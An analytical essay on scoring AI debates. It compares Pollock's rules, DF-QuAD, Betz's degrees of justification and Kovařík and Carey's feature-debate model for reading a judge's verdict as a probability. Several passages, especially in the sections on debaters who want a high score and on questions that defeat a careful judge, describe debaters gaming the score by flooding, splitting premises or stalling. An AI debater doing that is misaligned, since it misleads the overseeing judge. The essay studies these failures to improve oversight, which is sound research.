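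Whatever its merits, the weakest-link rule would suit a debate that follows only one line of argument. Under this rule, an argument is only as strong as its weakest premise, so once an opponent finds that premise and shows how weak it is, the judge can rate the whole argument without examining the others. If strengths instead multiplied like the probabilities of independent premises, the judge would have to estimate the strength of every premise.

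Pollock's second rule gives a claim supported by several arguments the strength of the best one, although most people would expect two arguments to be better than one. He considers two people who each report that the president of Fredonia, an invented country, has been assassinated. The second report strengthens the case if people there speak independently, but weakens it if they confirm each other's stories mainly when they are making them up. Pollock therefore treats the pair of reports as one new argument, whose strength depends on how often claims with two such reports turn out to be true. An AI debate raises the same difficulty, because a debater can present one argument twice in different words.

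Pollock's third rule concerns objections. He compares two lotteries in which ticket 1 has one chance in a million of winning. The first lottery has nine other tickets and the second has 9,999, and in each lottery these other tickets all have the same chance as one another. In both lotteries it seems reasonable to conclude that ticket 1 will lose. The only argument against this is that some ticket must win and each of the others will probably lose. This argument is weak when nine tickets share nearly all the probability, and much stronger when thousands do. So Pollock thinks the conclusion about ticket 1 is less justified in the second lottery, even though ticket 1 has the same chance of winning in both.

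He turns this into arithmetic with three assumptions. Write J(x, y) for the degree of justification of a claim when its supporting argument has strength x and the opposing argument has strength y. With no opposition, J(x, 0) = x. If y is at least as large as x, J(x, y) = 0. And adding the same amount to both strengths leaves the result unchanged. When x is larger than y, subtracting y from both gives

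J(x, y) = J(x − y, 0) = x − y.

The result depends mostly on the last assumption, which the lotteries don't establish. They suggest that a stronger objection lowers the score further, but many formulas would have that property. Under subtraction, an argument of strength 0.9 facing an objection of strength 0.8 gets the same score, 0.1, as an argument of strength 0.2 facing an objection of strength 0.1.

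In the debate about the drug, suppose A (the trial) has strength 0.9, B (the objection about ages) has 0.8 and C (the reply to B) has 0.6. Without C, A would fall to 0.9 − 0.8 = 0.1. With C, B falls to 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2, so A has 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7. If C were as strong as B, B would fall to 0 and A would stay at 0.9. Under subtraction, as under Dung's rule, a fully answered objection has no effect on the argument it attacks.

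When an undercutting and a rebutting objection attack the same conclusion, Pollock subtracts the strengths of both. A trial of strength 0.7 would survive either an undercutting objection of 0.4 about the patients' ages or a rebutting trial of 0.4, but the two together reduce it to 0. Two undercutting objections of 0.4 would normally leave it at 0.3, because only the stronger of two undercutting objections counts.

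Pollock argues for this with a case about car insurance. Helen is a woman, and 3% of women drivers have an accident each year. She is also a reckless driver, and 10% of reckless women drivers have an accident each year. An insurer should use the 10% figure because it rests on more information. But the insurer is surer of her sex than of her recklessness, so by the weakest-link rule the argument for 3% is stronger. Her recklessness also undercuts the argument for 3%, and Pollock gets the right answer only by subtracting this objection as well.

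In *An analysis of critical-link semantics with variable degrees of justification*, Wei and Prakken (2016) object to how Pollock scores ties. Jones says that it isn't raining and Smith says that it is. If they are equally reliable, both claims score 0. If Smith is much more reliable, Jones's claim again scores 0. A claim that ties therefore gets the same score as one that loses badly, though the tied claim deserves more credit. Wei and Prakken modify the rule so that tied claims keep some justification.

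Many side disputes in a debate end without a clear winner, so it matters whether a tied argument can still weaken other arguments. Pollock imagines that Jones and Smith disagree about whether a forecast predicted rain, and that you then hear a second forecast of dry weather. Under his rule, the disputed forecast has a score of 0, so it does not weaken the second one. Under most other theories it still can, which is why some logicians call such arguments zombies. When Pollock raised the question at a workshop on defeasible reasoning, the participants could not agree. The answer is clearer for a judge who reports a credence. If she thinks the probability that the disputed forecast predicted rain is 0.5, she should be somewhat less confident that the day will be dry.

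### Scoring a whole tree of arguments

Dung's theory has inspired a family of rules that give every argument a number instead of accepting or rejecting it. Researchers call these rules gradual semantics. Philippe Besnard and Anthony Hunter proposed one of the simplest in 2001:

strength = 1 / (1 + the sum of the attackers' strengths).

In the debate about the drug, C has no attackers and scores 1. B has one attacker of strength 1 and scores 1/(1 + 1) = 0.5. A has one attacker of strength 0.5 and scores 1/(1 + 0.5), or about 0.67. Dung's semantics accepts A outright, while the gradual rule gives it a lower score than the 1 it would have if nobody had objected.

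A lasting penalty of this kind is defensible if the reply to the objection might be wrong, but the penalties add up. A claim that has faced two objections like B, each with an unanswered reply, scores 1/(1 + 0.5 + 0.5) = 0.5, the same as with a single unanswered objection. With four objections like B, each answered in this way, it scores 0.33. A claim that nobody has examined scores 1. Someone who thinks surviving criticism should raise confidence will find this order backwards.

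The rule reduces the advantage of speaking last. If each new statement attacks the previous one, the opening claim's score goes 1, 0.5, 0.67, 0.6, 0.625, 0.615 and eventually settles near 0.618. After half a dozen exchanges, a new statement barely changes the score, whereas under Dung's rule each new statement reverses the verdict. In the endless sequence that represents Shah's worst case, every argument scores 0.618, so the gradual rule doesn't distinguish honest arguments from dishonest ones either.

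Several recent AI systems use a rule called DF-QuAD, short for discontinuity-free quantitative argumentation debate. Freedman, Dejl and colleagues (2024), in *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification*, give its formulas. Every argument has a base score between 0 and 1, which is its strength before anyone supports or attacks it. The rule first merges the strengths of all the attackers into one number:

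a = 1 − (1 − v₁)(1 − v₂)…(1 − vₙ),

and merges the supporters into a number s in the same way. Two attackers of 0.5 give a = 0.75. If b is the base score, the final strength is

b + (1 − b)(s − a) if the supporters are stronger,

b − b(a − s) if the attackers are stronger,

and b if they are equal. With every base score at 0.5, C in the drug debate stays at 0.5, B falls to 0.25 and A falls to 0.375. If every base score is 1, A ends at 1 and B at 0, which agrees with Dung.

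The table compares the rules on this small debate and on the negation, conjunction and ignorance tests.

| Rule | A after C's reply | Claim and negation with equally good arguments | Conjunction of two claims at 0.8 | Before any objection or support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dung's stepwise procedure | Accepted | Neither accepted | No degrees to combine | Accepted if someone has put it forward as an argument |
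| Pollock's rules | Full strength, if A, B and C are equally strong | 0 and 0 | 0.8 | 0 without an argument |
| Besnard and Hunter's rule | 0.67 | 0.62 and 0.62 | 0.67 | 1 |
| DF-QuAD, with base scores of 0.5 | 0.38 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.98 | 0.5 |

Besnard and Hunter's rule gives a claim a score of 1/(1 + s), where s is the sum of its attackers' scores. A claim and its negation that attack only each other therefore both score about 0.62. These scores can't be coherent credences, because they add up to 1.24 instead of 1. A claim that scores 0.8 has attackers whose scores add up to 0.25. If two such claims have no attackers in common and their conjunction inherits the attackers of both, those attackers' scores add up to 0.5, and the conjunction scores 1/1.5, or about 0.67.

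DF-QuAD always passes the negation test if the base scores of the claim and its negation add up to 1 and every supporter of one attacks the other with the same strength. But it fails badly on conjunctions. If two claims with scores of 0.8 are entered as supporters of their conjunction, their combined support is 0.96, which raises the conjunction's score to 0.98. This happens because DF-QuAD treats each supporter as a separate reason and cannot represent that a conclusion needs both.

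Passing the negation test doesn't make DF-QuAD's output a probability either. An unopposed supporter of strength v always raises a claim's strength to at least v, however unlikely the claim was beforehand. In the earlier example of a drug with one chance in a hundred of working, the base score would be 0.01. A single favourable trial of strength 0.7 would raise the claim's strength to 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.7, or about 0.70, whereas the judge's credence after the trial was just under 7%.

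### Language models that score claims this way

Freedman and colleagues had language models write the arguments and supply the base scores. For each claim, a model writes one supporting and one attacking argument. In response to a second prompt, it rates its confidence that each argument is valid from 0% to 100%. DF-QuAD uses these ratings as base scores to compute the claim's final strength, and the system answers "true" if that strength is above 0.5. In a deeper version, the model also writes one argument for and one against each of the first two arguments, which makes seven statements including the claim. The same model writes and scores both sides, so there are no debaters with opposed interests.

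For example, when asked directly, the model Mixtral said it was false that Spain once banned Kepler's works. With the argument method, it scored the supporting argument 0.85 and the attacking argument 0.70, and the claim's final score was 0.75. DF-QuAD gives that result only if the claim's base score was about 0.71. From a neutral base score of 0.5, the same arguments would have raised the claim only to 0.575.

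The choice of base score also had a large effect on accuracy. Freedman and colleagues tested seven models on three sets of 500 claims, half of them true, and tested a larger model, GPT-4o, on the medical set only. GPT-4o was right on 85% of the medical claims when asked directly. When every claim started at 0.5, so that only the arguments could move the score, accuracy was 74% with two arguments and 76% with six. When the model supplied its own base score, accuracy was 83% with two arguments and 80% with six, close to the 82% it reached by stating its confidence without arguments. Guessing would give 50%, so the arguments carry information about truth, but much of the accuracy came from the model's initial estimate of the claim.

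The second layer of arguments resembles a longer debate, in which each side answers the other's points. With a neutral start, this layer raised accuracy by at most four percentage points in 15 of the 22 combinations of model and claim set that Freedman and colleagues report, and lowered it in five.

Freedman and colleagues mainly wanted to let people inspect and correct a model's reasoning, and the method has a clear advantage for this. A user who spots a fallacy can lower that argument's score and recompute the result. In one case, lowering an attacking argument's score from 0.9 to 0.5 changed the result from an incorrect "false" to a correct "true". They also prove that, under DF-QuAD, the claim's strength never falls when a user raises the score of an argument on its side, including one that attacks an attacker.

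The verdict depends heavily on the scores the model gives its arguments. *Evaluating Uncertainty Quantification Methods in Argumentative Large Language Models* (Zhou, Dejl and colleagues, 2025) compared four ways of obtaining these scores. One asked the model directly, and the other three inferred its uncertainty from how much its answers varied across repeated samples. Asking directly gave the best accuracy in 25 of 36 set-ups and was not significantly worse than the best method in the other 11. With GPT-4o mini, two arguments per claim and a neutral starting score, it reached 75% on a set of claims about common misconceptions, while the worst alternative reached 51%, about the same as guessing. Both methods used the same rule for combining scores, so the pattern of support and attack contributed almost nothing without informative scores.

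Zhou and colleagues also treated the final strength as a probability that the claim is true. They measured it with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the truth (1 or 0). Asking directly had the best Brier score in 18 of the 36 set-ups. A ranking of four methods doesn't show that any of them is well calibrated, though Zhou and colleagues take their results as support for the idea that a model's stated confidence can be. The comparison also favoured asking directly, because the other methods needed an extra step to convert their outputs to a scale from 0 to 1. Zhou and colleagues think this step probably hurt those methods. They used small models and ran each experiment once.

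Later systems keep the same basic design. *MArgE* (2025) combines arguments from several language models, and *ArgLLM-App* (2026) turns the method into an interactive tool. Both still reduce the final strength to a yes or no when they verify a claim. In *MArgE*'s account of the method, a strength of exactly 0.5, the cut-off, counts as true, while Freedman and colleagues count it as false. A claim that starts at 0.5 and has equally strong arguments on both sides therefore gets opposite verdicts under the two rules.

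Giovannelli and Kent (2026), in *Multi-Agent Debate for Belief Optimization in Defeasible Domains*, describe a system in which several AI agents defend rival positions before an adjudicator. It is designed for questions on which better reasoning could in principle defeat any position, which makes Shah's worst case hard to avoid. Each agent keeps a list of its definitions, assumptions, evidence and claims, with a strength between 0 and 1 for each item. No claim may be stronger than the weakest item it depends on. The strength of the agent's overall thesis, under the default setting, is

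thesis strength = (average strength of its n claims) × n / (n + 1).

Each agent tries to make this number as large as possible. Giovannelli and Kent expect cross-examination to discourage inflated strengths, because the other side can attack them. They say that the strengths of individual items can be read as credences. The weakest-link limit doesn't fit that reading, since a claim can be very probable even when one piece of evidence for it is doubtful. The thesis strength is even less like a credence. A thesis that rests on one claim of strength 0.9 scores 0.45, which is lower than the 0.54 for a thesis that rests on nine claims of strength 0.6. A theorem with a single flawless proof could not score above 0.5. In Giovannelli and Kent's experiments, the value system assigned to the adjudicator largely determined the direction of the debates, so a high score may show mainly that a position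 suited the adjudicator.

### How much attack a position can withstand

*Elements of Computational Philosophy, Vol. I*, by Bricman, Bezou-Vrakatseli and colleagues, proposes two measures designed with debates between language models in mind. One of them, ArgRank, scores the parties to a debate of any length by treating their statements as a network. It borrows from methods that estimate a node's authority from its connections, such as Google's original ranking of web pages. It was inspired by coherentism, the view that beliefs are justified by how well they fit together, and by a school of argumentation theory in which an argument is valid if no opponent has a strategy that would undermine it.

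Bricman and colleagues then trained a model, DebateGPT, to earn high ArgRank scores in debates against itself. This training is only as good as the score, since a debater might learn to make many statements that support one another, whether or not they are true. The team reported "fundamental issues" in summarizing its tests, along with opportunities for improvement, so an ArgRank score is not yet a usable measure of anything about the claim.

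The other measure, *bounded defensibility*, is how much computational effort a group of arguments can withstand before an opponent defeats it. Bricman and colleagues mention three limits on that effort: time, the number of attempts, and the attackers' reasoning ability. This measure gives Demski's fallback a scale. If false claims can be defeated with less effort than true ones, the least effort needed to defeat a claim is some evidence of whether it is true.

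Bounded defensibility differs from a credence on all three tests. A claim and its negation can both withstand many attacks, as positions on old philosophical questions do. A conjunction is at most as defensible as its weaker part, because defeating one part defeats the whole. Before anyone has attacked a claim, its defensibility is unknown. A claim that survives a thousand attempts has a defensibility of at least a thousand attempts, and only a successful attack shows where the limit is.

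Whether survival is also evidence of truth depends on how often the attacker defeats true claims. The likelihood ratio of survival is the share of true claims that would survive divided by the share of false claims that would. If a weak attacker defeats 30% of false claims and 5% of true ones, the ratio is 0.95/0.70, or about 1.4, which moves a judge from even odds to a credence of 0.58. A stronger attacker that defeats 90% of false claims and 20% of true ones gives a ratio of 0.80/0.10 = 8 and a credence of 0.89. An attacker persuasive enough to defeat 98% of false claims and 95% of true ones would be the hardest to survive, but the ratio would drop to 0.05/0.02 = 2.5 and the credence to 0.71. A stronger attacker therefore makes survival better evidence only if the extra strength defeats mainly false claims. Survival also depends on the defender's skill, since a good defender can save a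 false claim and a poor one can lose a true one.

Bricman and colleagues point out that failing to disprove a claim proves the claim when the search for counterexamples is exhaustive. One method of proof in logic works this way. It searches systematically for any situation in which a formula would be false, and the formula is proved if none exists. Nobody can check every possible objection in open-ended natural language, so a claim that survives debate has only withstood the objections tried so far.

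Some true claims would not survive objections. Demski supposes that Plato ate fish for lunch two days before he met Socrates, but that no evidence of this remains. An opponent can defeat the answer "fish" by pointing out that nobody has given any reason to believe it. Shah replied that the honest answer is that the question can't be settled with the information available. A debate scored by surviving objections would favour Shah's answer over "fish", even though "fish" is true.

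## Justification as the share of coherent positions

Rules such as DF-QuAD turn the arguments in a debate into numbers that don't behave like probabilities. In *On degrees of justification* (2011), Gregor Betz, a philosopher at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, proposed a measure that also starts from the arguments but does behave like a probability, under a condition explained below. It is calculated by listing every way of answering "true" or "false" to all the sentences in a debate, removing those that conflict with the arguments, and finding the share of the rest in which the disputed claim is true.

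### Counting positions

In Betz's theory of dialectical structures, a debate is a set of arguments, each with one or more premises and a conclusion. One argument supports another if its conclusion is one of the other's premises, and attacks it if its conclusion contradicts one of them. Every argument must be deductively valid, meaning its conclusion has to be true if its premises are. People rarely argue this strictly, so whoever reconstructs the debate has to add the missing premises. "Patients who took the drug recovered faster, so it works" becomes valid with the extra premise that only a working drug could explain the faster recovery.

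A *complete position* assigns "true" or "false" to every sentence in the debate, and a *partial position* does so for some of them. Betz (2011), in *Revamping Hypothetico-Deductivism*, gives three conditions for a complete position to be coherent:

- sentences that mean the same have the same value;
- contradictory sentences have opposite values;
- no argument has only true premises and a false conclusion.

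A partial position is coherent if someone could extend it to a coherent complete one. The degree of justification of a claim t is then

Doj(t) = coherent complete positions on which t is true / all coherent complete positions.

Suppose a trial has reported that the drug works, and everyone in the debate agrees that a sound trial gives the right result. Let t be "the drug works" and p be "the trial was sound". The debate contains one argument, from p to t, and there are four complete positions.

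| p: the trial was sound | t: the drug works | Coherent? |
|---|---|---|
| True | True | Yes |
| True | False | No |
| False | True | Yes |
| False | False | Yes |

The claim is true on two of the three coherent positions, so its degree of justification is 2/3.

The other debater now cites a second trial, which reported that the drug does not work. Let q be "the second trial was sound". This adds an argument from q to not-t. If t is true, q must be false and p can be true or false, which gives two coherent positions. If t is false, p must be false and q can be true or false, which gives two more. Since t is true in two of the four coherent positions, the score falls to 1/2.

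The first debater replies that the second trial used expired pills, which would make it unsound. Call this new premise r. If t is true, q must be false, but p and r can each be true or false, so there are four coherent positions. If t is false, p must be false, and q and r can't both be true, which leaves three. The score rises to 4/7, or about 0.57. As with Besnard and Hunter's rule, the reply reverses only part of the drop caused by the objection.

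The claim stays below 2/3 because nobody has established that the pills had expired. Betz handles established facts with a conditional version of the measure, which counts only the positions that agree with them. If the judge accepts r, then q is false in every position still counted, and the claim returns to 2/3. The conditional measure also handles complete defeat correctly. Once the judge accepts that something else explains the faster recovery, an argument that relied on ruling this out has no effect, and a claim with no other arguments returns to 1/2. Once she accepts that the second trial was sound, the claim falls to 0.

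Betz (2011), in *Justifying Inference to the Best Explanation as a Practical Meta-Syllogism*, applies the conditional version to a medical discovery. In the 1840s, the physician Ignaz Semmelweis wanted to know why more women caught childbed fever in the first division of his Vienna hospital than in the second. Medical students, who also handled corpses, examined the women in the first division, while midwives trained in the second. In Betz's reconstruction, the hypothesis that contamination from corpses caused the fever starts at 0.16, below rough examinations at 0.25 and epidemic influences at 0.21. When Betz adds Semmelweis's three main observations, including the drop in cases once students disinfected their hands, the corpse hypothesis rises to 0.30, while rough examinations fall to 0.23 and epidemic influences to 0.17. The final ranking is right, but 0.30 would be a strange measure of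 how confident Semmelweis should have been.

### When the scores are probabilities

The standard rules of probability, Kolmogorov's axioms, require that no probability is negative, that a certainty has probability 1, and that the probabilities of two incompatible claims add up to the probability that one or the other is true. Shares of positions always satisfy the first two. The third can fail because coherence, as Betz defines it, depends only on the arguments in the debate, and debaters rarely state trivial ones.

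A debate about a drug might contain three claims, "the drug helps", "the drug harms" and "the drug helps or harms", and a single argument, that the drug doesn't harm if it helps. There are then six coherent positions. "Helps" is true on two of them, "harms" on two, and "helps or harms" on three, because nothing connects it to the other two claims. The scores are 1/3, 1/3 and 1/2, so the first two don't add up to the third. Adding three arguments fixes this: from "helps" to "helps or harms", from "harms" to "helps or harms", and from "helps or harms" and "doesn't help" to "harms". Three coherent positions remain, and the scores become 1/3, 1/3 and 2/3. Betz's theorem that degrees of justification are probabilities assumes that the reconstruction includes such arguments wherever they are needed.

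When that condition is met, the measure matches a credence on two of the three tests used for other readings. The values of a claim and its negation always sum to 1, because every complete position makes exactly one of them true. If two claims from unconnected parts of a debate each have a value of 0.8, their conjunction has a value of 0.64. However, every claim starts at 1/2 before any argument, whereas a credence can start anywhere. The measure also ignores the weight of evidence, so a claim with one argument on each side has the same value of 1/2 as a claim nobody has discussed.

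A score can obey the axioms without being the probability that the claim is true. *Degrees of justification*, part of the documentation for taupy, a program that computes these scores, explains a score as the chance that the claim is true on a coherent complete position drawn at random, if all such positions are equally likely. Betz does not claim that they are. He adds that the measure is not meant to explain what people ordinarily mean by probability, as when they call it improbable that someone will win the lottery.

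A claim's share of coherent positions can differ greatly from its probability. In Pollock's ten-ticket lottery, ticket 1 has one chance in a million of winning. If the debate contains only a sentence for each ticket stating that it wins, and arguments that exactly one ticket wins, there are ten coherent positions, one for each possible winner. Ticket 1 loses in nine of them, so the claim that it will lose scores 0.9, although its probability is 0.999999. The odds make no difference because only deductive arguments can rule out a position, and the odds don't entail which ticket wins. Statistical evidence about a drug raises the same problem.

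### Robustness and truth

Betz needs another reason to prefer claims with high scores, and he appeals to *robustness*. A position is robust if a person can keep holding it coherently whichever of the other sentences in the debate turn out to be true. In the debate with one trial, someone who believes that the drug works can accept either that the trial was sound or that it wasn't, but someone who denies that the drug works must also deny that the trial was sound, and will have to give up that view if an audit shows that it was. Because nobody knows during a controversy what further criticism will establish, Betz thinks it reasonable to prefer positions that are likely to remain coherent.

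This explains why a debater would want a robust position better than it explains why a judge should believe one. The safest course is to assert nothing, since the empty position is compatible with every coherent one and scores 1. To justify accepting the most robust explanation of some evidence, Betz also has to assume that people should accept one of the available explanations. He grants that the most robust explanation may still be false, either because nobody has thought of the true one or because an implausible hypothesis is correct.

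A link between high scores and truth would make the case much stronger. In *Debate Dynamics*, Betz (2013) used computer simulations of debates among many artificial participants to study whether controversy brings opponents closer to the truth. In his 2011 papers, he reports that the simulations suggest degrees of justification may indicate truthlikeness, meaning how close a position is to the truth even if parts of it are wrong. He says only that this finding would strengthen his case "if actually correct".

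Justification in this sense should have some connection to truth, because a valid argument can't have true premises and a false conclusion. The position that gets every sentence right therefore always stays coherent, and each new argument can rule out only positions that contain a mistake. If the debaters went on until a single position remained, it would be the true one. But a debate that stops earlier can mislead, because its arguments may have ruled out mostly positions that were right about the disputed claim and wrong about something else.

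How the debaters choose their arguments therefore matters. *Polarisation, diversity, and dialectical structures* (Kopecky, 2025) describes simulations in which agents take turns adding arguments and revise their beliefs when other agents' arguments require it. The agents' beliefs moved apart when they argued only from their own point of view, and closer together when they took account of what others believed. Every agent followed the norms of rational belief in both cases. Handfield, Garcia and colleagues (2025) modelled debaters who want to find the truth but also dislike changing their minds, and found that each has a reason to leave the work of exploring other views to someone else. Debaters in an AI debate are rewarded only for winning, so they have even less interest in the truth for its own sake. Results about simulated participants who revise their own beliefs may not carry over to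 them.

### Debaters who want a high score

Betz wrote about scientific and philosophical controversies. The calculations below apply his definition to AI debates and are not his.

Suppose the judge's graded verdict is the claim's degree of justification, and one debater wants it to be high. With one argument from p to t, the score is 2/3. The debater adds a second argument from a new premise s, perhaps that an unpublished trial was sound and also found a benefit. Nobody has checked s. If t is true, p and s are both free, which gives four coherent positions. If t is false, both must be false, which gives one. The score rises to 4/5. With n such arguments it is

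2ⁿ / (2ⁿ + 1),

so ten of them take the claim to about 0.999. The premises can all be false, as long as nobody has shown this. Under Pollock's rules, by contrast, a second argument adds nothing unless it is stronger than the first.

If the opponent produces m arguments of the same kind for not-t, the score becomes 2ⁿ / (2ⁿ + 2ᵐ). The odds of t are then 2ⁿ to 2ᵐ, so each supporting argument doubles them and each opposing argument halves them. A judge would report the same numbers if she started at even odds and gave each argument for t a likelihood ratio of 2 and each argument against it a ratio of 1/2. She would need to know only that the arguments' premises were new and unsettled, not what the arguments were about.

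This gives debaters a bad incentive. Suppose one argument supports t and the opponent has one reply left. If the opponent gives an unproved reason to reject p, the score falls from 2/3 to 3/5. If the opponent ignores p and offers an equally unproved argument for not-t, the score falls to 1/2. A debater trained on this score would learn to answer weak arguments with more weak arguments instead of refuting them. In Irving and colleagues' game, a debater can win by refuting a single point, which is much of why lying is risky.

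When every statement attacks only the one before it, debaters have less incentive to keep talking. As statements are added, the opening claim's score goes 1/2, 1/3, 2/5, 3/8, 5/13 and settles near 0.38. The last statement in a long debate therefore changes the score little, as under Besnard and Hunter's rule, but Shah's worst case remains unsolved.

The score also depends on how finely someone divides the premises. "The trial was sound" might become two premises, "the trial had enough patients" and "nobody tampered with the data". If t is true, both are free, which gives four coherent positions. If t is false, at least one of them must be false, which gives three. The score drops from 2/3 to 4/7, although the debater has made the same argument in more words. With k premises it is

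2ᵏ / (2ᵏ⁺¹ − 1),

which approaches 1/2 as k grows. Debaters would therefore want to pack their own case into a few large premises and to insist that the opponent spell out every assumption. A careful argument would score lower than a vague one.

Betz thinks it is an advantage that the scores depend on the reconstruction of the debate, because the measure can then explain why a hypothesis becomes more or less worthy of belief as people argue about it. That is a good defence when someone has added a new argument, but it doesn't help when two people reconstruct the same argument differently and get scores of 2/3 and 4/7.

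Betz himself discusses another distortion, which arises when a reconstruction covers only part of a controversy. Each implication of a hypothesis is another way for it to be false, so a sentence's score falls just because it is used as a premise. In the debate with one trial, p starts at 1/2 and falls to 1/3 once a debater uses it to argue for t. In an example from Betz, one hypothesis neatly explains two facts, while its rival explains only one of them, and clumsily. Before he counts the facts as evidence, the better hypothesis scores 0.19 and its rival 0.48. After he counts them, the better hypothesis leads by 0.44 to 0.33. He calls the low starting score partly an artefact of such a small example, and expects it to disappear when the reconstruction covers enough of the debate. An AI debate that follows a single line of argument will often cover too little for that to happen.

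### Possible repairs

The judge could first decide which premises to accept or reject, and then use the conditional version of the measure. This works well against arguments she can see are bad. If she rejects s, the argument from s stops affecting the score, and ten arguments with absurd premises have no effect either once she rejects those premises. If she accepts that the trial had enough patients, splitting that premise no longer lowers the score, which returns from 4/7 to 2/3.

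However, if she settles every sentence except t, the claim can only score 0, 1/2 or 1, depending on whether the accepted premises entail that it is false, leave it open, or entail that it is true. Any other score comes from sentences she has left open, and the measure treats these symmetrically, whether she finds them nearly certain or barely credible. In an AI debate, these sentences are likely to include the most important premises, since the judge knows less than the debaters.

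Another possibility is to set rules for the reconstruction. A neutral model could write out the premises, so that neither debater controls how finely they are divided, and the judge could compare several reconstructions to see how much the score varies. The rules could also limit each side to the same number of arguments. This stops one debater from flooding the debate, but if both use their full allowance on independent arguments with one unsettled premise each, the score is always 1/2, so someone still has to judge which premises are plausible.

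*Evaluating dialectical structures with bayesian methods* (Betz 2008) had already described a way to include such judgments, by treating the arguments in a debate as constraints on a person's credences. If an argument leads validly from p to t, her credence in t must be at least as high as her credence in p. If another leads validly from q to not-t, her credence in t can be at most 1 minus her credence in q. A judge with credence 0.8 that the first trial is sound and 0.6 that the second is sound is therefore incoherent, because her credence in the claim about the drug would have to be at least 0.8 and at most 0.4. To become coherent, she has to trust at least one of the trials less.

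Cheap arguments do much less damage here. If a debater offers n arguments with independent premises, and the judge gives these premises credences c₁ to cₙ, her credence in t must be at least

1 − (1 − c₁)(1 − c₂)…(1 − cₙ).

If the judge's credence in each of ten premises is 0.5, her credence in the conclusion must be at least 0.999, almost exactly what counting positions gives. If her credence in each premise is 0.01, the minimum is only about 0.10. Splitting a premise in two makes no difference if her credence in both halves together equals her credence in the original. The formula assumes that the premises are independent, and Betz's method makes a similar assumption about arguments for the same conclusion. A debater who presents one doubtful study in ten ways would violate the independence assumption.

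The constraints usually leave the judge a range of possible credences. If she gives 0.5 to the only trial being sound, her credence in the drug can be anything from 0.5 to 1, and she has to choose a value using whatever else she knows. Betz's later measure avoids such choices. Etemadoleslami Bakhtiari (2023), in *Justifying Ockham's Razor within Betz's Theory of Dialectical Structures*, prefers it to subjective Bayesianism because it gives a clear method for calculating starting credences, while subjective Bayesianism allows any that obey the rules of probability. If judges assign their own credences to the premises, two who trust the same trial to different degrees can again reach different verdicts from the same transcript without either making a mistake.

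## What a probability reading assumes about the debaters' arguments

Suppose a judge who reasons perfectly reports her credence in the claim after an AI debate. She knows little about the question beyond what the debaters told her. Her evidence is *selected evidence*, meaning that a party with an interest in the outcome chose to show it to her. Her credence is a good guide to the claim only if it is close to the one she would have had after seeing everything relevant.

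Reading the verdict as a probability assumes that the debaters find the strongest arguments on both sides and have room to present them. It also assumes that they are about equally able and that each corrects the other's false statements.

### Feature debate

Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, built a simple mathematical model for studying such conditions, which they call *feature debate*. The world is an endless list of features, each a number between 0 and 1. The question asks for the value of some quantity f that depends on the features and also lies between 0 and 1. For a yes-or-no question, f is 1 or 0. It can also be a probability, such as the probability that a drug works given all the features. The debate has four steps:

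1. Both debaters see the whole world and state their answers, a₁ and a₂, at the same time.
2. They take turns revealing one feature each for N rounds, with a randomly chosen debater going first.
3. The judge calculates v, the expected value of f given the 2N features she has seen.
4. The first debater receives |v − a₂| − |v − a₁|, and the other receives the negative of this.

Each debater wants the judge to end up closer to its own answer than to its opponent's. The judge starts with the correct prior probabilities and updates them correctly. Kovařík and Carey leave lies out of the model because the judge can check one feature per debate. If the opponent points out a lie, the judge can confirm it and penalise the liar, so debaters have no incentive to lie.

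Speaking second is never a disadvantage in this game, because the second speaker can respond to everything the first has revealed. L is the judge's final value if the second speaker wants it low, and H is her final value if the second speaker wants it high. L is at most H, and the best answers for both debaters lie between L and H. The true value may lie outside that range. The largest error a well-played debate can produce is the distance from the true value to L or H, whichever is further away.

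If f depends on at most N features, L and H both equal the truth, because each debater has N turns and can reveal every relevant feature alone. This is no longer guaranteed when f depends on N + 1 features. Kovařík and Carey construct such questions for which the winning answer is wrong by 1, the largest possible error, in some worlds, and others for which it is wrong by 1/2 on average.

The prospects are better if a few features matter much more than the rest. In another version of the model, each statement reveals only one binary digit of a feature. If the first feature can change f by at most L*/2, the second by at most L*/4, and so on, where L* is a fixed number, the error after N rounds is at most

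L* / 2^⌊√N⌋,

where ⌊√N⌋ is the square root of N, rounded down. With L* = 1, the error is at most 1/16 after 16 rounds and 1/32 after 25, even though the question may depend on infinitely many features.

### Questions that defeat a careful judge

Some questions need a longer case on one side than on the other, and Kovařík and Carey call these questions unfair. Suppose a drug counts as safe only if it passes ten independent tests, each with a prior probability of 0.5, and it has passed all ten. In four rounds, the debater arguing for safety can reveal four passes, while its opponent talks about irrelevant facts. The judge's credence that the drug is safe is then the probability that it passed the other six tests, which is 1/2⁶, or about 0.016.

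For other questions, the answer stays uncertain until the end. In one of their examples, the claim is that an odd number of features have the value 1. If each feature is equally likely to be 0 or 1, the judge's probability stays at 0.5 until she has seen every relevant feature, because the last one can always reverse the answer.

The judge can also alternate between being confidently right and confidently wrong, even if she reasons correctly throughout. Suppose five features each have a 1% chance of being 1, and all five happen to be 1. As the debaters reveal them one at a time, her credence that the number of 1s is odd goes from 0.05 to 0.96, 0.03, 0.98, 0.01 and finally 1. If the debate stopped after four features, she would report 0.01 for a true claim.

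A dishonest debater can also use up the honest debater's turns. It might reveal that a laboratory freezer failed, an unlikely problem that would ruin the trial. The honest debater then has to use a turn to reveal that the samples were in a different freezer, which is equally unlikely. The judge's confidence returns to where it started, but the honest debater has one fewer turn for its own case. Stalling works even better if each problem takes several turns to explain away.

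Kovařík and Carey suggest detecting some of these failures by swapping the speaking order. The error is at least half the gap between L and H and can be as large as the whole gap, so if the order makes a big difference, the debate is probably far from the truth. But a small difference doesn't show that the verdict is accurate. In the example of the ten tests, the order makes no difference and the verdict is still badly wrong.

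### Twelve clues against eight

The way selecting evidence distorts a judge's credence is easiest to see when the evidence consists of separate clues. In one example, twelve independent clues favour a claim and eight oppose it, each with a likelihood ratio of 2 in favour of its own side. If the judge starts at even odds and sees all twenty, her odds are 2¹² to 2⁸, or 16 to 1, which is a credence of 0.94. If each side may show only four clues, she sees four against four and reports 0.5.

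Kovařík and Carey give a general formula for independent evidence. Likelihood ratios multiply, so their logarithms add. If each debater shows its strongest clues,

log-odds on all the evidence − log-odds after the debate = unshown evidence for the claim − unshown evidence against it,

with each clue measured by the logarithm of its likelihood ratio. A verdict is therefore right only if the unshown evidence on the two sides balances. In this case the debaters have left out eight clues for the claim and four against it, a difference of four doublings, which accounts for the missing factor of 16.

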